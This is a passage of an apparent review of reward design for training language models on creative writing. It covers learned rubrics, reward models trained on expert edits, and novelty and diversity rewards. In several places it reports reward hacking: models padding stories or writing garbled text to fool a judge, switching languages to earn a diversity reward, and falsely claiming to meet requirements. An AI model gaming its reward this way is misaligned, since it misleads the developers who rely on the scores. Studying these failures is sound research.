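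A model may be rewarded for an idea at one training step but not at later ones. In the published algorithm for OnlineRubrics, the list of new criteria starts empty at every step, so the extractor has to identify the same merit again each time the prompt recurs. RARE saves its revisions, but later revisions can replace them.

Changing criteria also make training scores hard to compare. A score of 0.8 may reflect a different standard late in training than it did early on, so a model could improve while its score stays flat, or its score could rise because the criteria became easier. Researchers avoid this problem by evaluating the finished models on fixed criteria. Rezaei and colleagues' test sets, for instance, contain only criteria that people wrote in advance.

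Fixed tests make the comparison fair, but they don't measure the merits that the extractor discovered. They can show that revising the rubric improves the qualities people foresaw, but not that it recovers the ones they missed. Including a general criterion for originality does not necessarily solve this problem. Tian and colleagues' twelve measures include distinctiveness, but on 2D animation scripts the model trained with a fixed shared rubric already scored 99.37 out of 100 for it, leaving almost no room to detect an improvement.

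Human readers could notice qualities that the fixed measures don't cover. Tian and colleagues had five computer science doctoral students compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote them. Three students read each pair. The majority preferred the script from the model trained with flaw-based replacements in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed-rubric model in 13. The students judged overall quality and were told to consider each script's fit to the request, coherence, filmability and dramatic quality. Their preference is good evidence that the scripts improved, but it doesn't show whether any became more original.

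## Rubrics learned from expert writing

Developers can also derive criteria from admired books and papers instead of model answers. If a rubric scores an expert's text below a model's attempt at the same task, the rubric may be at fault, and developers can revise it until the expert's text scores higher. In the Meta paper *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a training method.

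### Filling in a missing section

Li and colleagues removed one section (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) from computer science papers and had a language model write it from the rest of the paper. The model had to stay within about 15% of the original's length. Without a limit, models wrote sections up to three times as long, which tended to raise their scores.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each acted as both writer and judge. When a judge simply chose the better of the two versions, it preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write a prompt for generating a rubric for each missing section. Under those rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

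The wording of such prompts helps explain the result. Under a basic version, the rubric writer had to "name the concrete claims, methods, results, or prior-work themes" that a strong section must convey. The resulting rubric is a checklist of the paper's contents, which a model can satisfy with what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper", a section that briefly restates everything.

Suppose a rubric for an introduction gives equal weight to the problem, the main idea, the method, the dataset and the exact results. An expert explains the first three very well and leaves the rest for later sections, scoring 9, 9, 9, 2 and 2, an average of 6.2. A model that covers all five adequately in the same number of words gets 7 for each, and so scores higher than the expert because the expert was selective.

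This is the same kind of contradiction as demanding more bins from the carry-home park plan. The rubric also has no criterion that rewards choosing well. But the rubric can't fully explain the judges' preference for the model's version, because they usually preferred it even when judging without a rubric.

### Revising the instructions until the expert wins

Li and colleagues' remedy, RL-XAR ("Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics"), changes the instructions for writing rubrics, so each new task still gets its own rubric.

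1. Collect expert texts, remove a part of each, and have a model write the missing part.
2. Use the current instructions to generate a rubric for each example. The rubric writer sees only the surrounding text, not the expert's version.
3. Have a judge score both versions. The gap is the expert's score minus the model's.
4. Give another model, the optimiser, the instructions, the scores and the judge's reasons, with the worst gaps first. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit forces it to merge criteria instead of adding more.
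5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the best instructions.
6. Train the model with the resulting rubrics as the reward. Then learn new rubrics against the trained model's writing, and continue until no gap can be found.

In a trial with 13 papers, the optimiser learned from eight and was validated on the other five. The average validation gap (the expert score minus the model score, each out of 10) began at −4.2, became positive at the fourth iteration and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth. Over the run, the model's average score fell from 7.6 to 2.7, which accounted for about three quarters of the change in the gap. The experts' average rose from 3.4 to only 5.0, even though the rubrics were designed to favour them.

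The strictness of the learned instructions may be one reason. They include the phrase "Omission Is a Virtue" and give 35% to 40% of the weight to keeping out material that belongs in another section. An abstract may describe broad gains but not exact results, and a single violation should limit a criterion to 5 out of 10, so one exact figure would lower an otherwise perfect abstract's score by about two points.

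Yet good abstracts often include exact figures. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports in its abstract that the strongest AI systems won only 23.0% of decisive comparisons with human literature reviews. That is more informative than saying AI systems did worse. The original rubrics penalised experts for omitting details, but the learned ones can penalise them for being specific. Later rounds could soften this rule, but only if it narrows the gap in the examples the optimiser works from.

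### Scores from the rubrics that trained the model

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, on 2,244 missing sections from 561 papers. They used two rounds of learned rubrics for training and kept a third for testing.

They also ran one round of the method on stories and one on Wikipedia articles. In the story task, the model read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300. The novels used to learn and test the rubrics were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. In the Wikipedia task, the model wrote sections of articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured".

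The table shows some of the test scores, with GPT-5.6 as the judge. The scale sets the human original at 10, so a model can score above 10.

| Writer | Papers, round 1 | Papers, round 2 | Papers, round 3 | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
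| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues rank paper writers by their lowest score across the three rounds. The trained model ranks first among the models with 9.6, ahead of Claude 5.5 Opus with 9.4. But it was trained on two of the three sets of rubrics, and on the third it only ties with Claude 5.5 Opus. The third set was also the hardest for the trained model, because the optimiser had designed those rubrics to expose the model's remaining faults. Its rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on that set is therefore better evidence of improvement than its ranking.

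The second round's rubrics reflected the particular faults of one version of the model rather than a general standard of expert writing. Eight of the ten models tested scored above the human originals on them, including Qwen3.5-27B before any training. The optimiser had learned the rubrics against Qwen3.5-27B after one round of training, and that version scored only 7.0.

The story scores have a more direct problem because the model was trained and tested on the same learned rubrics, with only the judge changed. The model's sentences averaged 13 words before training and 27 after, compared with 17 in the novels, so by this measure training moved it further from the novelists' style. Li and colleagues reduced the average to about 20 words by multiplying the rubric reward by a score for matching the original passage on 12 countable features, such as sentence length and semicolons. The rubric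 score stayed at 8.2, so the rubrics apparently did not capture the difference.

On Wikipedia the model improved only from 2.7 to 4.0. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training was too weak. Another likely reason is that they deliberately chose little-read articles, whose facts a mid-sized model may not have learned and a better rubric can't supply.

### Sixteen to two and nineteen to one

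Human comparisons avoid the circularity of the rubric scores. Using their own papers, Li and colleagues blindly compared sections written by the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.5-27B. They preferred the trained version 16 times and the untrained version twice. For stories, the result was 19 to 1 in favor of the trained version.

Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, but the raters had designed the method, so independent ratings would be more convincing. The untrained model often wrote mini-papers full of numbers, and its stories relied on similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". Someone who had spent months studying these habits could probably recognise the model's outputs without a label, and might dislike the same habits the rubric penalises.

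The raters also didn't compare the trained model with the human originals or with stronger models such as Claude 5.5 Opus. The results show that the model improved by its developers' standards, but they don't show that it writes as well as an expert.

### When the expert's text is not the better one

RL-XAR always treats the expert's text as the better of the pair. Li and colleagues didn't have people compare the originals with the models' versions to check this. If a model's introduction was better, the first judges were right to prefer it, and the optimiser learned to reverse their verdict.

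Zhao and colleagues found independent support for the assumption in a similar kind of writing, literature reviews. They collected about 3,000 judgements from 105 researchers, who compared anonymous reviews on topics they knew. The researchers preferred the human review in 77% of the decisive comparisons with AI systems. On the Elo scale used in chess, their judgements put the human reviews at 1669 and GPT-5.2's at 1449, while an LLM judge reversed the order, with ratings of 310 and 2490. The researchers' ratings imply that a human review would beat GPT-5.2's about 78% of the time, whereas the LLM judge's ratings imply that it would almost never win.

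The assumption is less safe for fiction. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), writers trained in master's programmes and AI models imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Similarly trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts when the models had only received a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpts when the researchers had fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a preference of 82.7% for the human writers before fine-tuning and 62% for the AI afterwards. After learning what they had chosen, some of the expert readers began to question their own criteria for good writing.

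These human writers were imitating acclaimed authors, so the result doesn't show that the AI beat the authors themselves. But if a developer used the imitations as expert examples and paired them with the fine-tuned model's outputs, they would mark the wrong text as better in about 62% of the pairs.

The stopping rule offers little protection, because an optimiser can find a gap between any two groups of texts that differ consistently, even if the only difference is old-fashioned punctuation. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a method for training on expert demonstrations, partly guards against this by training a critic that compares the model's answer with the expert's and can declare a tie.

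Li and colleagues offer some evidence that their rubrics detect more than human authorship. The human papers' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. If the rubrics only recognised human text, the lead would not be expected to vary in this way. However, the measure of writing quality they describe is a rating by Muse Spark 1.1, a language model. They also used these ratings to choose the 13 expert papers, which is awkward because the study begins by showing that LLMs misjudge expert writing.

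### A reward trained on experts' edits

Researchers can also have experts improve a model's text instead of comparing it with something the experts wrote independently. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with quality scores from 1 to 10 before and after. They trained a small language model on these to choose the better of two paragraphs and to score a single one. The model has no written criteria, so it can respond to qualities nobody listed, but it gives no reasons for its scores.

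The two paragraphs in each pair have nearly the same content, so the model can't learn to reward coverage. But this also limits what it can learn about originality. An editor who removes clichés from a paragraph about a family Christmas usually leaves the premise alone, so the model can learn how to express an idea better but little about which ideas are worth expressing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the reward model on five sets of comparisons, where it chose the preferred text 74.3% of the time overall.

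| Judge | AI imitation against published fiction | Student imitation against acclaimed author |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 99.8% | 67.3% |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o with no examples | 7.5% | 47.7% |

An AI detector scores perfectly on the first set without measuring quality, because the human text is always the right answer. On the second set, which has only human writing, the detector does no better than guessing. The reward model does better than that, so it has learned something beyond how to distinguish human text from AI text, though much less than its near-perfect score on the first set suggests. The 67.3% also depends on the researchers' assumption that the acclaimed author's paragraph is better, which they didn't check with readers.

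Nine professional writers took part in another test of the reward model. For each of 100 AI drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions. Three of the writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward. The highest-reward edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

Across all pairs, the writers preferred the text with the higher reward 66% of the time. This rose to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point, but an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when they differed by half a point or less. This human evidence is stronger than Li and colleagues' because the raters were independent professionals. However, it is still about edits of AI drafts, and agreement would be hard to raise to 100% when experts often disagree with each other.

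Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model was not fully able to reward high-quality human writing, which was better than anything in its training data. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, scored 10 each, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, scored 7.5 each. After retraining, the model gave the work of 50 acclaimed authors a median score of 8.9. Most of those authors were not in its training data, so it had generalised. But the added scores were based on who wrote a paragraph rather than how good it was, so even a weak paragraph by an award-winning author would have received a perfect 10.

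### A style with no precedent

Learning rubrics from expert writing can recover merits that rubric writers overlook. The first rubrics did not credit deliberate omission, and the optimiser added it as a criterion because the expert texts kept losing marks for leaving things out. The learned story rubrics may also have steered the model away from stock similes, a modest gain in novelty over typical model writing.

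However, the optimiser works on averages, so it favours merits that many experts share. In the paper trial, it learned from 32 sections. A new criterion that gives one unusual section 4 more points raises the average gap by only 0.125, while one that gives every expert section half a point more raises it by 0.5. Because length is limited, the optimiser is likely to drop the first criterion.

The tasks also reward writing that fits existing material. The story instructions require the model to match the author's established voice, style and tone and not to shift genre, so a brilliant continuation in a new voice would fail. An abstract has to represent research that already exists, so most of its originality comes from the paper. The results are therefore better evidence of skilled writing within a form than of original work.

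Li and colleagues compare their method to generative adversarial networks, in which one network, the generator, makes images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. *CAN* (2017) criticises such networks as "emulative". If the discriminator learns from existing art, the generator succeeds by making images that look like existing art and is not rewarded for making anything creative.

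Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, apply a discriminator to stories, and their mathematics makes the limit precise. They multiply a quality reward by the discriminator's estimate of the chance that a person wrote the story. For an ideal discriminator that looks at the type of story, this chance is:

D = h ÷ (h + m)

Here h is the share of human stories of that type, and m is the share of the model's. Suppose 10% of human stories end with a dream but 30% of the model's do. D is then 0.25, so the reward discourages dream endings. If 2% of human stories are told through letters and only 0.5% of the model's are, D is 0.8. The method therefore favours styles that are more common in human stories than in the model's. Damani and colleagues found that it raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22% and produced more varied stories than training on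 the quality reward alone.

But if no human story in the data uses a certain style, h is zero, so D and the whole reward are zero too, however good the story is. A real discriminator may still score the story above zero if it resembles human writing in other ways. A written rubric can allow even more styles, because a criterion like "every sentence serves the argument" doesn't specify one. How much the rubric allows depends on which regularities the optimiser turns into rules. If every admired park plan of the past had bins, a rubric learned from those plans could easily require them.

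Image models offer an example of the risk. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that a reward model trained on people's preferences gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images can score 10 to 15. The model's developers had trained it only on pairs of images where they were more than 95% confident of the annotators' preference, which removes the disagreements that unusual art tends to cause. This is only one painting, and the model learned from ordinary preferences instead of masterpieces. But Guo and colleagues point out that critics also rejected Expressionism and abstract art at first, so a standard learned from the experts of the time might have done no better.

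Zhao and colleagues gave their judge examples of experts' choices and writing, which raised its rank correlation with the experts from 0.467 to 0.792. But they warn that such a judge may favour mainstream academic styles and discourage valuable unconventional work.

To test whether a learned rubric penalises new styles, researchers could learn one from novels published before a literary movement began. They could then use it to score the movement's early works alongside conventional novels of the same period that present-day experts rate equally highly. Lower scores for the early works would show that the rubric penalises the new style. Researchers would need to take care when using a current language model as the judge, because its training data already reveals which movements succeeded.

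## Rewards that combine requirements, whole-answer judgement and novelty

A rubric learned from admired work may give no credit to an unprecedented style. Developers can try to correct this by rewarding novelty directly, alongside quality. Researchers have tested several such rewards since 2025, mostly to stop models from giving everyone the same few answers.

This sameness comes largely from training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of AI fiction, cites findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety, and that base models, which haven't had this training, are better at creative writing than the versions that have.

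Even a perfectly fair reward can make original answers disappear. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse how training affects several kinds of answer that are all correct. GRPO gives them equal advantages, so on average their relative shares stay the same. But each update uses a small random sample of answers, so the shares drift, much as neutral genes do in a small population. In the simplest genetic model, a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, so an idea found in 1% of good answers would disappear 99% of the time if training went on long enough. A penalty for departing from the starting model works against this drift. Even so, removing a rubric's bias may not be enough to preserve original answers, which is a reason to give rare good answers extra reward.

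### Why adding a novelty bonus fails

The simplest way to do this is to add a novelty score to the rubric score. Suppose the council compares three park plans. The best conventional plan scores 0.9 on the rubric and the carry-home plan scores 0.5, as before. A nonsense plan to train squirrels to eat the litter scores 0.2 because it includes a cost estimate. All the numbers in this example, including the novelty scores, are illustrative.

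| Plan | Rubric score | Novelty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional plan | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Carry-home plan | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Squirrel plan | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

The carry-home plan now scores highest, but the nonsensical squirrel plan scores higher than the sound conventional plan. If these three plans formed a GRPO group, the conventional plan's advantage would be −1.22 and the squirrel plan's would be zero. Training would make the conventional plan less likely and neither reinforce nor discourage the squirrel plan.

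Changing the weight on novelty helps only within a narrow range. In this example, a weight between 0.8 and about 0.93 ranks the carry-home plan first and the squirrel plan last. Below 0.8 the conventional plan wins, and above 1.2 the squirrel plan wins. Another set of plans would have a different range, or none at all, so no single weight is safe for every prompt.

Existing measures of novelty have the same weakness. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) tests the words that models list in response to a cue, and it uses random words as its example of maximum novelty. It therefore compares novelty only among models whose words fit the cue well enough.

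Multiplying the two scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) defines creativity as novelty times quality. If the rubric score is used as the quality score, the conventional plan gets 0.18, the carry-home plan 0.35 and the squirrel plan 0.19, so the nonsensical squirrel plan still scores higher than the sound conventional one. Multiplication filters out nonsense only if its quality score is close to zero, and a rubric that awards points for any cost estimate won't score it that low.

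### Learning more from unusual winners

Novelty can instead determine how much a model learns from a preference, without affecting which answer people preferred. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers. DPO makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser. Their version multiplies the usual training loss by the winner's deviation:

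loss for a pair = −d × log σ(β × (gain of the winner − gain of the loser))

A story's gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the model in training than under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The deviation d is the winner's average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. Chung and colleagues rescaled d so that the most typical story gets 0 and the average is 1.

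A strange story that loses gets no reward for its novelty. For example, if people prefer both of the other park plans to the squirrel plan, the squirrel plan's novelty of 0.95 doesn't count toward its reward.

The researchers used stories from a Reddit forum where several people answer each prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. Five of the researchers compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written each set. They preferred the best story from their 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o's in 68% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 24%, and found their model's sets more diverse every time. When they compared their model with ordinary DPO, they favored theirs on diversity by 62% to 26%. They also favored it on quality, by 50% to 34%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The method seems to increase variety without an obvious loss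 of quality, although the raters had designed it and read only summaries.

Some of the variety in the trained model's stories may come from ignoring the prompt. One prompt was a line spoken to a trembling lover who has just become king. All four of GPT-4o's stories were about self-doubt in a new role. The trained model's stories included one about a bear prince who becomes king and one about a child who discovers while diving that the family hunts sea spirits. Judging by its one-sentence summary, the diving story has little to do with the prompt.

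The method also needs many answers to each prompt. Quality fell when there were four or fewer, probably because the most typical story in each set has a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from comparisons in which that story is preferred. Chung and colleagues fixed this by setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or by choosing better stories, but either change lost some of the added diversity.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single deviation with a weighted sum of scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. Adding the scores is less risky here than in the park example, because the sum only scales how much the model learns from a human preference. A nonsensical answer can have a high total, but the total has no effect unless raters preferred that answer to another.

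One study trained versions of a model on 42,058 pairs of answers to creativity tests. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task, people judged the version that combined diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than every baseline, including GPT-4o. A version that also used a quality score did slightly worse. The comparisons covered only four prompts, and people judged creativity, so the results don't show which version they would find more useful.

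Filtering the training data may also have removed some original work. The researchers used judge response theory to drop uninformative raters, perhaps including some perceptive ones. They also kept only answers on which raters fully agreed, and acknowledge that this may hide disagreement. The trained models were also more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The cause may be the tests of malevolent creativity in the training data rather than the novelty scores, but none of the four scores measures safety.

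### Multiplying quality by diversity

Reinforcement learning can reward both properties while the model writes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their method DARLING and use this reward:

reward = quality × share of the other answers with a different meaning

A reward model, which predicts people's preferences, scores the quality of each whole answer. A separate classifier identifies which answers mean the same thing. If a model writes four jokes and two use the same pun, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two each have a diversity of 1.

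The table compares DARLING with GRPO on quality alone. The story rating is an Elo rating based on an LLM judge's verdicts.

| Model | Training | Chat win rate | Story rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | Quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | Quality only | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
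| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the smaller model's variety, while DARLING preserved it and improved quality more. Li and colleagues think that rewarding diversity makes the model explore more, which helps it find better answers. But rewarding diversity can also make a model ignore what the user wants. When told to name a single place to buy a wallet and give no explanation, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version named three different shops in four answers and explained each choice.

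They also tried adding quality and diversity instead of multiplying them, after putting both on the same scale. The 8B model's chat win rate was 53.2% with addition and 55.2% with multiplication, and the results on creative prompts were practically equal (69.2% and 68.8%). This is weak evidence for multiplication. One likely reason for the small difference is that a trained model seldom writes complete nonsense, which is the case where the two methods differ.

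The measure of diversity mattered more. Rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings cut the 8B model's distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, models learned to earn this reward by switching languages or reflecting on how hard the problem was, and their accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO (22.5% against 23.4%). With the classifier, accuracy rose to 26.9%. The classifier's version gives a wrong mathematical answer no reward, however unusual it is, because its quality is zero.

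Other measures treat duplicates more strictly. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* scores a group of answers by the determinant of a table of their similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. In a larger group, a single pair of identical answers makes the determinant 0 but barely changes the average distance.

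Any of these measures may miss what readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity still write stories that converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening.

### Different from the batch or different from the past

DARLING compares an answer only with others from the same batch. Suppose a model writes eight park plans. Seven use the carry-home idea, and one adds more bins.

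| Plan | Diversity within the batch | Novelty against past plans |
|---|---|---|
| Each carry-home plan | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| More bins | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The most conventional plan gets the highest diversity score because it differs most from the other answers. A diversity reward therefore favours whatever the model currently writes too rarely. If the carry-home plan has a quality of 0.85 and the conventional one 0.6, the two ideas earn equal reward under DARLING when about 59% of the answers use the carry-home idea. This keeps both ideas in use, which may be what a brainstorming tool needs, but it doesn't push the model towards ideas that nobody has tried.

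*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gives extra weight to correct solutions that use uncommon strategies, but it measures how uncommon a strategy is only among answers to the same problem.

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) had models write 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured diversity as the average distance between those answers, and deviation as the distance from each answer to the nearest of 64 written by the original model. The last column of the table counts answers that were good enough, far enough from the original model's, and different in meaning from one another.

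| Training | Quality | Diversity | Deviation | Good, novel and distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality × distance | 87.5 | 26.0 | 14.1 | 6.0 |
| Quality × distance, with deviation reward | 77.3 | 34.0 | 25.6 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| DARLING, with deviation reward | 88.4 | 18.0 | 24.7 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 31.2 | 21.2 | 16.1 |
| Creative priming, with deviation reward | 85.7 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 22.8 |

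"Quality × distance" is a GRPO version of Chung and colleagues' method. With the deviation reward, DARLING's answers moved about as far from the original model's answers as the other methods' answers did, but they stayed much closer to one another, so the model had mostly shifted to a new cluster of answers.

The way each method scores quality may explain part of the contrast. DARLING multiplies by the raw quality score, so a better answer always earns more. The distance method passes the score through a gradual threshold, which gives half credit at a score of −5 and 99% at 0, so improving an answer beyond that adds little to the reward. With the deviation reward, the distance method's combined scores for quality, novelty and variety peaked when it trained on 32 answers per prompt and fell at 64. Between 8 and 64 answers, deviation rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1.

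Their own method trains a second model to write a short piece of advice, or primer, for each prompt, and leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. For a prompt about a time traveller, one primer was to describe an object that shouldn't exist in that era. GRPO rewards primers that lead to good, varied answers unlike the original model's, so it doesn't directly reinforce any particular answer. The primers also worked with models that weren't used in training. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's distinct answers from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, and its quality score from 90.2 to 94.3.

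These are large gains, but an LLM judge scored quality on six fixed criteria plus one to three written for each prompt. The study therefore shows that priming produces more variety among answers that pass a rubric, but not whether it also produces excellent answers that would fail one. Albalak and colleagues also note that a primer can only bring out what the answering model can already write.

They also point out that an idea stops being new to a model once the model has produced it. They compared answers with a fixed set from before training, so a model could give the carry-home plan to every council for years and keep getting the same credit for novelty. Adding the model's past answers to the comparison set would prevent this, but then two models with different histories would be tested against different sets.

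### Checking workability first

The squirrel plan fails a question that the other two pass, which is whether the council could carry it out. A gate is a check like this that an answer must pass to earn any further reward. Suppose a judge also gives each workable plan a holistic score. The reward could then be:

reward = gate × holistic score × (1 + novelty)

| Plan | Gate | Holistic score | Novelty | Reward |
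|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional plan | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Carry-home plan | 1 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 1.445 |
| Squirrel plan | 0 | not needed | 0.95 | 0 |

These illustrative numbers give the intended order, but the result depends on the holistic judge. The carry-home plan would have won 0.85 to 0.6 without any credit for novelty. That credit only adds a margin for error, so the plan still wins if the judge scores it above about 0.42. If the judge favours the conventional plan, as the rubric does, and scores it 0.9 against 0.5 for the carry-home plan, the conventional plan wins 1.08 to 0.85. The formula can make up for a mild bias against original work but not a strong one.

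Researchers have built several kinds of gate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, trained a model to reword solutions to mathematics problems. Leaving out the weights, their reward is c + c × (naturalness + diversity), where c is 1 if the rewording is still correct and 0 if it isn't. They measure diversity only among correct rewordings, so incorrect ones don't affect the others' diversity scores. A program checks the final answer before an LLM judge checks the reasoning. A park plan has no final answer for a program to check, so its gate would depend on a judge's opinion.

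If every answer in a group fails a strict gate during training, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) avoids this by withholding only the diversity reward from answers below a quality threshold, so the model still learns which of them were less bad. *CreativeGame* (2026), a system that designs video games, adds up scores that include novelty, then multiplies the total by 0.25 if the game is barely playable and by 0.5 if it fails a test run. A factor of 0.25 would cut the squirrel plan's sum from 1.15 to 0.29, well below the other two plans.

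Models can also learn to fool a holistic judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored whole stories during training. By step 10, characters were exchanging dramatic lines that contradicted each other and meant nothing. Garbled text appeared by step 15, and by step 25 stories ran well past 2,000 words with needless scenes and epilogues. The researchers added a penalty for each habit as they found it.

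### A layered design

The evidence suggests a way to combine these parts. The following design is a proposal, not a tested method.

1. Check a few preset requirements that every acceptable answer must meet. Answers that fail get no credit for quality or novelty.
2. Compare the remaining answers as wholes, and turn the results into a holistic score.
3. Give a limited bonus for novelty, but only to answers with an adequate holistic score.
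4. Score the answers on a full rubric as well, without using it in the reward. Where it strongly disagrees with the holistic score, have experts rate the answer blind.

The requirements are the easiest layer to judge, because a judge only has to answer a few yes-or-no questions about each plan. Choosing them takes more care than writing an ordinary rubric. The carry-home plan lost three points under the original rubric for not adding bins, but it would be eliminated if "more bins" were a requirement. "Says how litter will leave the park" would be a safer requirement. A model could also pass by falsely claiming to meet a requirement, such as by calling a plan fully costed but giving no figures. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges sometimes missed such gaps. The best evidence for pass-or-fail requirements comes from mathematics, where they are easiest to enforce. Safety should be a requirement too,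 given the toxic text that Ismayilzada and colleagues observed.

Whole-answer comparison takes more computation. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first. Giving each answer only four opponents reduces the 28 to 16. The results from JudgmentBench and from comparative judgement in schools support comparing answers over scoring them, though neither tests original work separately. The main risk is that the model learns to win comparisons through length and false depth. Developers could look for such habits during training and add penalties, as in other forms of rubric revision. A judge that explains its choices would make the habits easier to find. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a judge of this kind to analyse several aspects of a story's quality before deciding.

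For the novelty bonus, the council would need a collection of past park plans, to which it should add the model's own earlier answers. Measuring distances from these takes little compute, but automatic measures of novelty are weak, and a model can raise its score through odd wording or formatting. In Albalak and colleagues' tests, the distance method tended towards very short answers and DARLING towards long, heavily formatted ones, so part of the deviation measured for both was probably style. The tests support counting novelty only among good answers, since the distance method produced almost as many distinct answers as priming but far fewer that were also good and novel.

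The novelty bonus needs a limit because a poor plan can pass the workability check. With a holistic score of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.7, such a plan would get 0.765 and beat the conventional plan's 0.72. If only plans with holistic scores above 0.5 can earn the bonus, the poor plan gets 0.45. But with a strict threshold, a small error by the judge can change the reward a lot, because the same plan with a holistic score of 0.51 would get 0.867. Phasing in the bonus would reduce this jump.

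Expert review costs the most per answer, so experts should review only some answers, such as those where the rubric and holistic scores strongly disagree. If that happens on 2% of 10,000 answers, having five experts rate each of those 200 answers would take 1,000 ratings. The experts should see neither score and explain their ratings only after giving them. If they agree with the holistic judge, their reasons can show what the rubric omits or contradicts, but if they agree with the rubric, the model may have fooled the judge.

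The evidence for this layer is indirect. Panels of experts can rate creative work reliably, and Mahmoud and colleagues exposed reward hacking by comparing judgements made with and without a rubric. Review would miss answers that exploit flaws in both the rubric and the judge, as well as original answers that both undervalue, so the experts should also rate a random sample of the answers not selected for review. Golden tickets could partly offset any bias against novelty that the experts share.

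### When a plain rubric is better

Many tasks don't need a combined reward. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation is valuable in brainstorming but is a fault where an answer has to be factual or safe. A single question can call for both consistency and variation. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get consistent facts about drug interactions and safe doses, but may benefit from a varied choice of treatments. A fixed rubric suits the drug facts, and it could also require several treatment options without specifying which ones.

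A plain rubric is also better when the user has specified what the answer must contain, as with a form or a set of formatting rules. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which checklists of separately verifiable items consistently outperformed reward models that give one overall score. A plain rubric is better, too, when people need to know in advance how an assessor will score them, or need grounds for an appeal.

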